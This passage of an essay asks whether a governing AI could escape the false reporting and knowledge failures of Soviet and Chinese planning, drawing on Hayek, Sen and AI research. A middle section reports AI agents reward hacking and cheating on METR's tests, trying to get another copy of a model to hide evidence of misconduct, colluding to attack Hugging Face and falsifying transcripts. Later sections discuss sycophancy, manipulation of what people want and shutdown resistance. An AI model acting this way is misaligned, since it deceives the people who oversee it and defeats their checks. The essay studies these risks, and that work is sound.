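Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies would grow apart as they adapted to different work, and that it might be hard to merge what they had learned into one mind. An employer could prevent this by constantly replacing them with copies of a single version, but the version that was best on average might be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also argued that creatures with identical values can still co-ordinate badly. This is true, but it matters less here because poor co-ordination doesn't give them a motive to lie.

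Copies can also differ from the start because of their instructions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes two copies of the AI model Claude, one instructed to book a user's flight to Istanbul and the other to book a flight to Copenhagen. They run on the same software, but each has a reason to be wary of the other. According to the paper, agents in this position can be expected to hedge and protect themselves as people do, and to share more permissions only as they become confident that their goals match.

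In the Soviet Union, conflicts of interest came largely from the posts people held, as the contrast between the ministers and Gosplan showed. If a governing AI told one copy to maximise Hunan's harvest and another to keep the relief budget low, it would recreate such conflicts. Copying removes conflicting interests only if training has actually made the copies care about the result for the whole country. There is already evidence that AI agents sometimes misreport their own work.

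Even perfectly loyal copies would have a weakness that a crowd of human officials does not. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that when the same agent works in many places, its mistakes may be correlated and fail to cancel out. Suppose *n* officials each estimate a harvest, with a typical error of *σ*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The typical error of the average is

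*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If a hundred officials each have a typical error of 20 percent and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has a typical error of only 2 percent. If the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is one half, the average has a typical error of about 14 percent. If all the errors are identical, the figure is 20 percent, however many copies of an AI the government consults. The copies' errors would be honest, since no copy gains from them, but a copy that checked the estimate might well have the same fault and approve it.

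### Patel's two reservations

Patel does not think a firm can rely entirely on its own planning, however well its copies share information. He takes this point from the essayist Gwern Branwen, whose *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes organisations as having a fast inner method of making decisions and a slow outer test of whether those decisions work. Managers can use forecasts and computer models to make thousands of choices a day, but those methods may be badly biased. The outer test is bankruptcy, which is much slower and gives very little information, because a company that has made billions of decisions learns only that it has failed, not which decisions were to blame. But managers cannot prevent bankruptcy just by believing their own forecasts.

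A firm that misjudges its customers loses money to its rivals, and Patel expects markets to keep providing this test. A government has no such rivals at home, which is a serious problem for the comparison between a firm and a state. After people began dying under Beijing's plans for 1959, the government took more than a year to change the policy. If a governing AI both chose its own measures of success and produced the figures for them, it would have no independent way to discover a fault in either.

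Patel's other reservation is that the principal-agent problem between shareholders and the AIs running the firm would get worse. The AIs would know almost everything about the firm, while the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now.

Citizens under a governing AI would be in the same position as shareholders who delegate to managers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that people have only limited control over an agent acting for them, because tighter control reduces the benefit of delegating, and that AI agents raise similar problems. Citizens who checked every decision of a governing AI would be doing much of the governing themselves, but if they checked very few, they would depend on the AI's own reports.

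### What honest officials could not report

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that central planning faces a problem even when everyone reports honestly, because no single mind ever has the information needed to run an economy efficiently. He was answering economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who believed that a planning board with enough information could do so.

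Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might master scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances that soon change. A shipper may earn his living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, and other people know of an idle machine or spare stock that could fill a gap in supplies. Hayek wrote that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because compiling statistics means grouping together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter.

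Suppose two villages each need 60 tonnes of grain and truthfully report a harvest of 100. In one, 30 tonnes are damp and will rot by spring. If the state takes 30 tonnes of good grain from each, one village keeps 70 and the other has only 40 that will last, even though the state's total of 200 tonnes was correct. The planners could ask about damp grain next year, but the trouble then might be a broken mill or a sick ox. Hayek thought decisions that depend on such details had to be left to people on the spot.

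Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that they learn it through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, most of them without knowing why. In a famine, prices reflect the need for food poorly unless hungry people have money to spend, as the relief wages in Maharashtra gave them.

Removing every bonus and punishment would stop most lying, but it would not solve what Hayek considered the main economic problem, rapid adjustment to change. The Chinese famine involved both problems, since the rigid quotas that Meng and colleagues describe could have killed people even if all the reports had been honest. A governing AI that merely told the truth would not have solved the problem of adjustment.

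### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns knowledge that only local people had into data that can be sent elsewhere, and it lets headquarters process far more data. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive how loyal a customer was to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its sales records. AI can also learn experts' methods from transcripts of their work, and find patterns that no person would notice.

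Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she can still use that knowledge if she falls out with headquarters. In the model, it is better to leave her in control if nobody else can acquire her knowledge. If others can acquire it, headquarters can take over the café and co-ordinate it with the rest of the chain, but she then has less reason to make an effort.

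Let *N* be the number of cafés, all alike, and *K* the number that headquarters can keep track of. Co-ordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by *λ*, and *α* is the share of the original value she could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to create more value when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Central ownership is guaranteed to be better if the gain from co-ordination outweighs the managers' loss of motivation, and headquarters makes that gain only at the cafés it can keep track of. In a chain of 100 cafés with an *α* of 0.2, *λ* has to be more than about 6 to meet this condition if headquarters can keep track of 20 cafés. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, *λ* has to be more than about 1.2. Central ownership may also be better when *λ* is lower, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

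Some firms moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that managers were there to carry out the plan, not make it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers increased their combined share from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. They acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and large retailers also have other advantages, such as the ability to bargain for lower prices.

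They also describe several forces that still favour local decisions:

- Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a person notices in someone's face, and AI may do badly in rare situations for which it has little data.
- Messages take time to travel. A rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth, and even on Earth a delay of milliseconds can matter in combat.
- Nobody can write rules in advance for everything that might happen, so local AI systems may need the freedom to deal with surprises.
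- People may insist on human judges or pilots, and laws on competition and privacy may limit how much one organisation can control.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. But they may matter more in government, because famines and reactor explosions are rare. A system trained on ordinary harvests would have had few examples of what happened in 1959, and mishandling even one year in 100 can starve millions of people.

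Their model also leaves out the main problem in the Chinese and Soviet cases, false information, because it assumes that knowledge either reaches headquarters or doesn't. Zou (2025) argues in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that an AI planner would still have to get people to tell the truth and stop them from gaming its measures. Villagers who expected a levy would have as much reason to hide grain from an AI as from a Party secretary.

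More information also doesn't change what the centre wants. Acemoglu (2023) argues that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as he could. A better computer would have helped him find more grain to take.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that some knowledge cannot be passed to a central planner because nobody has it until people act. For example, Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman, a portable cassette player, in 1979, although the company kept finding no demand in its surveys for a player that could not record. People came to want the Walkman partly because it existed, so a planner could not have found that preference even with every earlier survey.

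The essay adds an example from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then realises it is only a clear container of marbles, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not thought of using them. On this view, competition rewards people for noticing such opportunities, and their successes and failures show others what works.

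Cosmos Institute also argues that an AI cannot replace someone like a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something, because the AI learned from data that people chose to record. This is less convincing. The essay concedes that people once considered driving a skill that could not be taught by theory, and that cars now drive themselves. An AI that dealt with borrowers directly could also collect its own experience.

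The Walkman argument is stronger, but it applies to some public decisions more than others. A government can find out whether people are eating without an inventor, but it needs somebody to try different farming methods to learn which one grows the most food. In 1958 China put almost its entire countryside into communes within months, so there were soon few independent farms left for comparison. A governing AI could do better by running trials and leaving some districts alone. But it would still choose which ideas to try, whereas in a market Morita could test one that nearly everyone around him thought was bad.

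### What is left of the four mechanisms

The arguments for a governing AI deal with different parts of the problem, and some of them would do nothing about false reports:

| Argument | What it could remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal copies replace officials | Inflated reporting between levels of government; fear of giving the centre true findings | Lies by people outside the government; findings the centre itself hides |
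| The centre reads raw records | Distortion in summaries; secrecy between departments | Records that were false from the start |
| AI makes local knowledge transferable | Some gaps in what the centre knows | All four mechanisms, wherever somebody gains from them |
| AI raises processing capacity | Delay and overload at the centre | All four mechanisms, though comparing more records would expose some lies |

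Of these failures, a governing AI could most plausibly avoid inflated reporting, provided the copies of itself serving as officials really are loyal. Larionov needed dozens of officials to sign false receipts, and loyal copies would have refused. But the Guangxi commune faked its harvest at the scales, so even an AI reading the original record would have been deceived. To catch the fraud, it would have needed a camera or satellite picture of the field, or a villager willing to talk.

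Copies of an AI would not need to keep secrets from each other, though the centre might still restrict what each copy could see, to limit the damage if somebody stole or corrupted one. The AI could also withhold information from the people who would still work in reactors, hospitals and fields. Chernobyl's operators would have been no safer under an AI that knew the control rods were dangerous and did not tell them.

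Whether findings are suppressed depends on what the centre wants the public to know. Stalin received the true census total and hid it, and loyal copies would have hidden it more reliably than his statisticians did. Kurman's recollections and the census papers survived partly because some of the people who handled them were not devoted to keeping the secret.

The efficiency argument is most worrying when applied to outside channels. If central control did become more productive, a governing AI would have a respectable reason to replace independent shops, farms and traders with its own operations. Each replacement might raise output but also remove someone whose prices or complaints could have shown that the AI was wrong. China closed its grain markets to plan better, years before the exaggerated harvest claims of the Great Leap. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that companies whose AI systems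 select and summarise information could also become gatekeepers of public debate.

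## Which of these failures could a governing AI reproduce?

Developers cannot yet guarantee that copies of an AI will care about what happens to the country rather than about how their work is scored. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI systems, the system tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score. If a false claim of success scores as well as a real one, training encourages both. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. A Soviet director who reported a nonexistent tractor to get his bonus was doing much the same.

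### Agents that cheat on tests

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to find out how long a task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. It estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the answer depended heavily on how it treated cheating, by which it means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids:

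| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

Anyone who took the model's results at face value would have judged it more than twenty times as capable as METR's usual method suggests. METR considers none of the three figures reliable. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, though it thinks the wording of instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

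An agent can exploit a faulty test without lying about it, but OpenAI also told METR of incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misconduct. OpenAI's published description of the model also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabrication, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed the misconduct and reported it. It would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could mean that a model is cheating less or hiding it better, and the files on Soviet plan fraud are ambiguous in the same way.

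OpenAI tries to avoid making the problem worse by not penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it acts. A model penalised for writing that it planned to cheat might still cheat but leave the plan out of its reasoning, much as Chinese officials stopped reporting poor harvests.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible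 tasks by mistake, a position similar to that of officials whose quotas were larger than any real harvest.

The agents also helped one another. Some joined experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. They began working together within hours, whereas Larionov had protected his subordinates in Riazan for years before they trusted one another with a large fraud. If copies of a governing AI cared mainly about their scores, their readiness to co-operate could make false reporting easier.

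This evidence comes from tests of programming and hacking, where finding a way round an obstacle is often appropriate. None of the tests had an agent report data such as harvest figures to a government. However, The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents involving agents from all the major AI companies.

Flattery can develop in a similar way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. The worker in Prendergast's model also earns more by agreeing with his boss. If a governing AI rated reports from subordinate systems by how closely they matched its own forecasts, it could train those systems to repeat the forecasts.

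### When the reward itself is false

A system can also receive a false reward when nobody is lying to it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They also describe a real boat-racing program that learned to earn a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

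In their model, each state of the world *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*), which measures how good that state really is. The learner sees only an observed reward:

observed reward in state *s* = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*))

The function *C*ₛ describes how state *s* distorts the reward. In most states it changes nothing, but in the shower it turns every reward into the maximum. This error is the same every time the robot steps into the shower, so it doesn't cancel out over many observations as random errors would.

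Suppose a governing AI has to choose between family farms and communes. The true reward is 1 if people have enough to eat and 0 if they do not. The AI tries both systems, but under each it hears only from the people living under that system. The family farms report 0 and the communes report 1. Four different situations would produce these reports:

| Family farms | Communes | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
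| 0 | 1 | Both reports are true |
| 0 | 0 | The communes are boasting |
| 1 | 1 | The family farms are hiding grain |
| 1 | 0 | The family farms are hiding grain and the communes are boasting |

If the AI knows that at most one report is false, it can rule out the last row. Communes are then at least as good as family farms, though people may be starving under both. If both reports could be false, the AI may be moving everyone into communes where they will starve.

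Greater intelligence would not help the AI choose between these explanations, because they all predict the same reports. Its conclusion would depend on what it believed before reading them. A cleverer AI might think of something else to check, such as the weight of the villagers' children, but it would then be relying on new evidence.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. For every possible world, they construct a second one in which good states are bad and bad states are good, with distortions that make the observed rewards identical. A learner cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns 90 out of 100 in one, it earns 10 in the other. So no method can guarantee good results when any distortion is possible.

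Knowing that its rewards may be false does not help a learner much. Everitt and colleagues consider a learner that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true ones, which it tries to maximise. Even if at most two states have distorted rewards and most states are fairly good, it can settle permanently on a bad one. With ten uncertain states, it could lose up to nine-tenths of the reward it might have had. A ruler who knows that some of his officials lie, but not which ones, has a similar problem.

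Independent data can solve this problem. Suppose people from the family farms and people from the communes visit each other, and each group reports on both systems. Both groups say that the farms are failing and the communes are succeeding. If at most one group is unreliable, their shared conclusion must be true, because at least one reliable group reported it.

If the two groups disagreed, the AI would need a third to decide between them. When at most *q* observers are unreliable, the AI can trust the majority if more than 2*q* report on the same thing. It needs three observers if one may be unreliable and 21 if ten may be. A single observer known to be reliable would also be enough.

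But the AI needs a rough estimate of how many observers could be wrong. Otherwise it cannot distinguish between everybody telling the truth and everybody repeating the same falsehood. Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that learns human values from stories but ends up receiving only stories about its own greatness. China's leaders were in a similar position in 1958, when they read about record harvests in newspapers they controlled.

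### How frightened citizens mislead a machine

Citizens are best able to tell a government how it is doing, but they may be afraid to. In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI could turn a dictatorship's concentration of information from a weakness into an advantage, because computers could learn what people want from records of what they do and say.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, expect AI to reinforce a dictator's mistakes instead. If the police train a system on arrest records to identify likely dissidents, it will direct them to the groups they already suspect. The resulting arrests then seem to confirm the system's predictions. This can happen in a democracy too, but the people affected there have a better chance of forcing the government to notice.

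They also discuss China's campaign against rural poverty, which its leader, Xi Jinping, presented as a triumph of big data and AI. Some officials moved villagers into city flats to improve the poverty statistics, and the villagers later fell back into poverty. Computers could process such statistics perfectly and still give Beijing the wrong answer.

Henry Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from a study by the political scientist Eddie Yang. In an abstract in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, Yang calls the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". In Wintrobe's account, a dictator learns less about his subjects as they become more afraid of him. Yang argues that the same problem affects an AI trained on what those subjects write.

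Suppose one post in a hundred criticises the government. A million posts then contain 10,000 examples of criticism for an AI to learn from. If arrests frighten people until only one post in 10,000 is critical, the same million contain 100. Collecting ten times as many posts raises this to 1,000, but the critical posts still come from unusually brave or careful people, so the AI learns little about what everyone else would say if they dared.

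Farrell (2023) reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang tested this on censorship. Yang rated the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a model from a Chinese social media company. AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more repression, and the drop was larger in a crisis, when people wrote more openly. Training on more Chinese data made almost no difference, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy considerably.

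The test measured whether AI could recognise forbidden opinions, not whether a government understands its people. Newer language models may cope better because they are trained on a much wider range of text. Foreign posts may lack the coded expressions that people use on Weibo, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes.

A reader of Farrell's post objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good information about public opinion. This is a fair point about how long a regime can last, but it doesn't show that the people it governs are safe, since the Party also stayed in power through the Great Leap famine.

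Other research suggests that AI is better at watching people than at learning what they think. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) found in *AI-tocracy* that automated censorship in China often made different decisions from human censors, but was useful for profiling users and sorting information. Facial recognition works even on people who hide their opinions. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reports research by the economist David Yang and colleagues that autocracies may have an inherent advantage in developing it.

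### The calibration dilemma

A government that uses AI to look for opponents must decide how suspicious someone has to appear before it acts. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If the threshold is low, the government punishes many innocent people and creates new enemies, but if it is high, the government misses real opponents.

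The dilemma is severe because real opponents are rare. Suppose there are 100 in a population of a million, and the system classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It identifies 99 of the opponents but also accuses 9,999 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of the people it accuses is an opponent.

A more accurate system would greatly change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can. If the system wrongly accused only one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse about 100 innocent people, and roughly half of its suspects would be real opponents. Their argument that people adapt is stronger. Once people learn which words or movements attract attention, they avoid them, so a system that was accurate last year may not be accurate now. In November 2022, protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden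 words to look for.

Those protests were against strict Covid controls, which relied on a phone app that showed people a green, yellow or red code. Beijing relaxed the controls on 7 December. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its controls until people resist and then suddenly loosens them. The example is imperfect because the codes were mainly meant to find infections rather than dissidents, and the economic cost also pushed Beijing to change course. In Henan that year, local officials reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them travelling to protest about their frozen bank savings. This abuse was deliberate, so a better threshold would not have prevented it.

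A governing AI that wanted to help people would also raise many false alarms when it looked for rare disasters, but these errors would do less harm. If it mistakenly sent grain to a hundred well-fed districts for every starving one it found, it would waste some grain, which is much less serious than imprisoning innocent people. It could therefore respond to quite weak signs of trouble.

### Blind spots that copies share

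A governing AI could not safely apply Everitt and colleagues' rule about majorities to copies of itself, because the copies might all have the same fault.

Using a rival company's AI would help only if it had different faults, and it may not if both were trained on similar text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web text of the kind developers use for training. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the proportion was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of them in.

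The researchers gave a small open model extra training on news scripted by the state to see whether it would change the model's answers. After training on 6,400 articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. These raters judged the Chinese answers more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone. For example, the Chinese answers might be more favourable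 simply because people who write in Chinese think better of China. ChatGPT and Claude come from competing companies, but both gave more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom, so they would not be fully independent checks on each other.

A governing AI could create a stronger version of this problem, although this is conjecture. It might produce most official statements, statistics and schoolbooks, and its successors would then learn from them. Even if no version lied, a mistaken belief about the economy could pass from one to the next, and each would find plenty of text that seemed to confirm it.

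If the AI governed only one country, foreigners might still notice its failures. Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl, an inspector from an American firm exposed TEPCO, and Yang's censorship model improved when it could learn from people writing outside China. A world government would have no foreigners to notice its failures. Another reader of Farrell's post recalled an old joke that the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist after communism had conquered the world, so that they would know the prices of goods.

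A world government would also have no neighbouring country with similar weather and better harvests to show that its farming policy had failed. It could leave some regions free to farm differently, but it would have to tolerate any evidence this produced against its own policy.

### A ruler who changes what people want

In the Chinese, Soviet and Romanian cases, people still wanted things their rulers were not giving them, even when they hid it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this concealment preference falsification. It is dangerous for a ruler because hidden anger can come out suddenly, as it did in Bucharest in 1989. If a ruler could change what people wanted, there would be no hidden anger, because people who said they were satisfied would be telling the truth.

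Suppose people's dissatisfaction is the difference between how much of something they want and how much the government provides. If they want 10 and receive 6, the government can satisfy them by providing 4 more or by getting them to want 4 less. An AI rewarded for satisfied citizens would score the same either way, so it would have a reason to choose whichever was easier. If it changed what people wanted, honest surveys, free newspapers and fair elections would all correctly show that people were content, and nobody would have falsified or withheld any information.

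This would not work well for famine, because people who have too little to eat die regardless of what they want, and somebody can count the deaths. It would be much harder to detect on questions where people's wishes are the main measure of success, such as how much privacy they should have, what work they should do or how much say they should have in making the law.

Rulers have long tried to shape people's wishes through schools and propaganda, but none of the rulers in these cases could tailor the message to each person and check whether it had worked. Nobody knows how far an AI could shape what people want. In 2022 Farrell and colleagues saw no good evidence that machine learning could control people's minds, and noted that companies had trouble using it even to get people to choose one of two nearly identical products. Waight and colleagues cite many later studies in which language models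 persuaded people. But changing someone's opinion on one question in an experiment is a much smaller effect than changing what a whole population wants.

Everitt and colleagues' model does not settle whether such a change would be a failure. They count inappropriate influence on the supervisor who gives the reward as corruption, but this assumes there is a true reward to compare with the one given. If people sincerely come to want less privacy, the AI could claim that less privacy is now better for them.

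Some changes in what people want are clearly good. Schools give children new interests, and former smokers are often glad to have lost the craving. One possible test of a change is whether people would approve of it if they knew how it came about. Losing the craving would easily pass if the smoker had asked for help quitting. But an AI that could change people's wish for privacy might also be able to make them approve of having been influenced.

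## What could do the work of elections and a free press under a governing AI?

An AI that could change what people want might also win every election, so keeping elections would not be enough to control it. Sen argues that democracies avoid famine because newspapers tell the government that people are starving (the information effect) and the risk of losing an election gives it a reason to act (the incentive effect). By the same reasoning, somebody would have to be able to discover a governing AI's mistakes, and the AI or its operators would have to lose something if they ignored them.

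### Who could find the mistakes?

Reporters who take their harvest figures from the government cannot tell whether the figures are false. Under a governing AI, reporters would need facts from sources other than the AI's own records, instruments and explanations.

Surveys could supply some of the information that elections and a free press provide. The surveys of Chinese mothers in the 1980s did not rely on the population registers, but they took place twenty years too late to help the famine's victims. A university could weigh a random sample of children every month and publish the results. It would need its own scales and interviewers, since a government can tamper with instruments it controls. It would also have to analyse the results without the governing AI's help.

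The AI's account of its own decisions would be a poor substitute for elections and a free press. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that courts and parliaments have centuries of practice at testing whether an official's stated reasons are his real ones, for example by cross-examining him under oath. Nobody has a reliable way to cross-examine an AI model, and the reasoning a model writes out may not match how it reached its answer.

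An AI can make millions of decisions, far too many for anyone to review one by one, but inspectors could check a random sample. If 1 percent of the decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling is much worse at finding rare failures. If one decision in 100,000 is wrong, the same 300 checks will almost certainly find none. The inspectors must also be able to recognise a bad decision. They could visit a village that the AI had classed as well fed and see whether it was, but they would have more trouble judging a reactor design.

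Hungry people would usually notice a famine before any inspector did, but their complaints might not get through. AI makes plausible letters so easy to write that a complaints office could receive far more than its staff can read. The office would then have to make complaining harder or let a machine choose which complaints mattered. Letting a machine choose would be dangerous if the AI that people were complaining about controlled it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest panels of randomly chosen citizens, which are harder to flood with fake participants because people can't nominate themselves.

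A free press also works partly because everyone can read the same article, so if a newspaper prints something false, its rivals can say so. People's conversations with an AI are private, so nobody else sees a slanted answer. If most people got their news from the governing AI, then during a famine it could reassure people in each district that the hunger was somewhere else.

### What would the AI lose?

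In the model of Sen's argument, a government sends relief only if the political damage it would suffer from a famine, *L*, is large enough to justify the cost. For an AI that did not care about staying in power, *L* would be zero.

People could threaten to shut down a governing AI, but the threat would influence only an AI that minded being shut down. Such an AI would have the same motive to hide a bad harvest as a Chinese county official did in 1959.

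Elections also replace governments as well as frightening them, and in Bihar it was the new government that declared a famine in 1967. Replacement works even on a ruler who feels no fear, so the closest equivalent under a governing AI would be giving people the power to suspend it or reverse its decisions without its permission.

The AI's human operators would be easier to influence than the AI, because they could lose money, their jobs or their freedom. A law could punish them for ignoring confirmed findings, but it would also give them a reason to stop anyone from confirming a finding, much as Larionov in Riazan had inquiries stopped. Penalties are therefore safest when the evidence comes from people the operators cannot fire.

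A law could also require grain to be released automatically when an independent survey found that deaths had passed a set level. The law would have to bar the AI from deciding whether deaths had passed that level, because the AI could otherwise avoid its duty to provide relief by not declaring a famine, as the governor of Bengal did in 1943.

### Rulers who needed their people

Rulers have also had reasons to look after people who could not vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. A state that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted willing soldiers had reason to grant political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

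AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems did most of the work, the state could fund itself by taxing the profits they generated. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders, and better surveillance could let the state stop a protest before it grew. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen gradually, without any AI seizing power, as governments replaced people with cheaper and more capable systems.

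Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about economic elites. A feudal lord lived off the food his peasants grew, so he depended on them, as he did on his steward, clerk and blacksmith. A rich family that owns a car factory today needs workers to build the cars and customers to buy them. If the family could convert the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household, it would need neither. The state would also have fewer sales and wages to tax.

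Carvalho doubts that moral commitment would replace this dependence, because elites who rarely met other people would feel less sympathy for them. He presents the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment and says they share an assumption that progress in AI will continue without interruption.

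Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less accountable, which is some evidence for the argument. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and Egorov and colleagues found a weaker link between oil and censorship in democracies. Institutions that developed while rulers needed their people may therefore survive after that need ends.

Dependence is also a weaker protection than this argument suggests. A ruler who needs a workforce has good reason to keep it alive, but he can't act on that reason unless he knows the workers are dying. The Chinese state depended on its peasants for grain in 1959 and still took so much that many of them starved.

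### A ruler who means well

One reply is that an AI with good aims would not need the threat of losing office. Sen's incentive effect exists because politicians care about their own careers, whereas an AI that cared about people's lives would send relief as soon as it learned of a famine. This reply is strong if the ruler's only fault is indifference, but much weaker if the ruler means well and is mistaken.

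Suppose such a ruler has introduced a new farming policy. He thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will kill a million people and a 90 percent chance that it will save a million. By his estimate, it will kill 100,000 people on average and save 900,000, so he continues. In general, let *q* be the probability he gives to the policy being deadly, *D* the number it would then kill and *B* the number it would otherwise save. If he places a value *v* on each life, he stops only when

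*v* × *q* × *D* > *v* × (1 − *q*) × *B*

The *v* cancels out, so a ruler who cared ten times as much about each life would make the same decision. He would stop only if he changed his estimates. Caring more would not have corrected Mao's apparent belief in 1958 that China had a grain surplus.

A well-meaning AI that took outside evidence seriously could correct itself. But if it had been right in 99 of its last 100 disputes with its critics, it would have good reason to think it was right in the next one too, and could then dismiss a correct warning of famine.

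A well-meaning AI might withhold a warning to avoid confusing the public, which was how Legasov defended the silence in Kyiv. Nobody could then correct the AI's judgement of the danger.

Even an AI with good aims would therefore need independent critics, and somebody able to stop it when it did not believe them. People with that power would sometimes overrule the AI when it was right. These mistakes would do less harm if outsiders could order relief or a temporary halt but not impose their own policies.

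### Six tests of a superhuman authority

It is also unclear whether people could control a ruler far more capable than they are, even if its aims were good. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI that at least tries to do the job people have given it. Its authority covers only a specified field, such as checking that countries keep a treaty, and national and local governments decide everything else. People can suspend or dissolve the AI, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Such an AI would have much less power than one that governs.

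Rost judges the arrangement on six criteria. He calls a failure structural if it would persist however people built the AI, as long as it was far more capable than its overseers:

| Criterion | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can judge the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
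| Subsidiarity | The AI decides only what lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Institutional resilience | The rest of government can cope if the AI fails | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
| Accountability | The AI explains itself and faces consequences | Failure that technical progress might resolve |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might resolve |

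The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them at will, even if he never does. A benevolent AI would fail this test of non-domination if people had no effective way to resist it. De Waal makes much the same point when he says that relief under a dictatorship is a privilege rather than a right.

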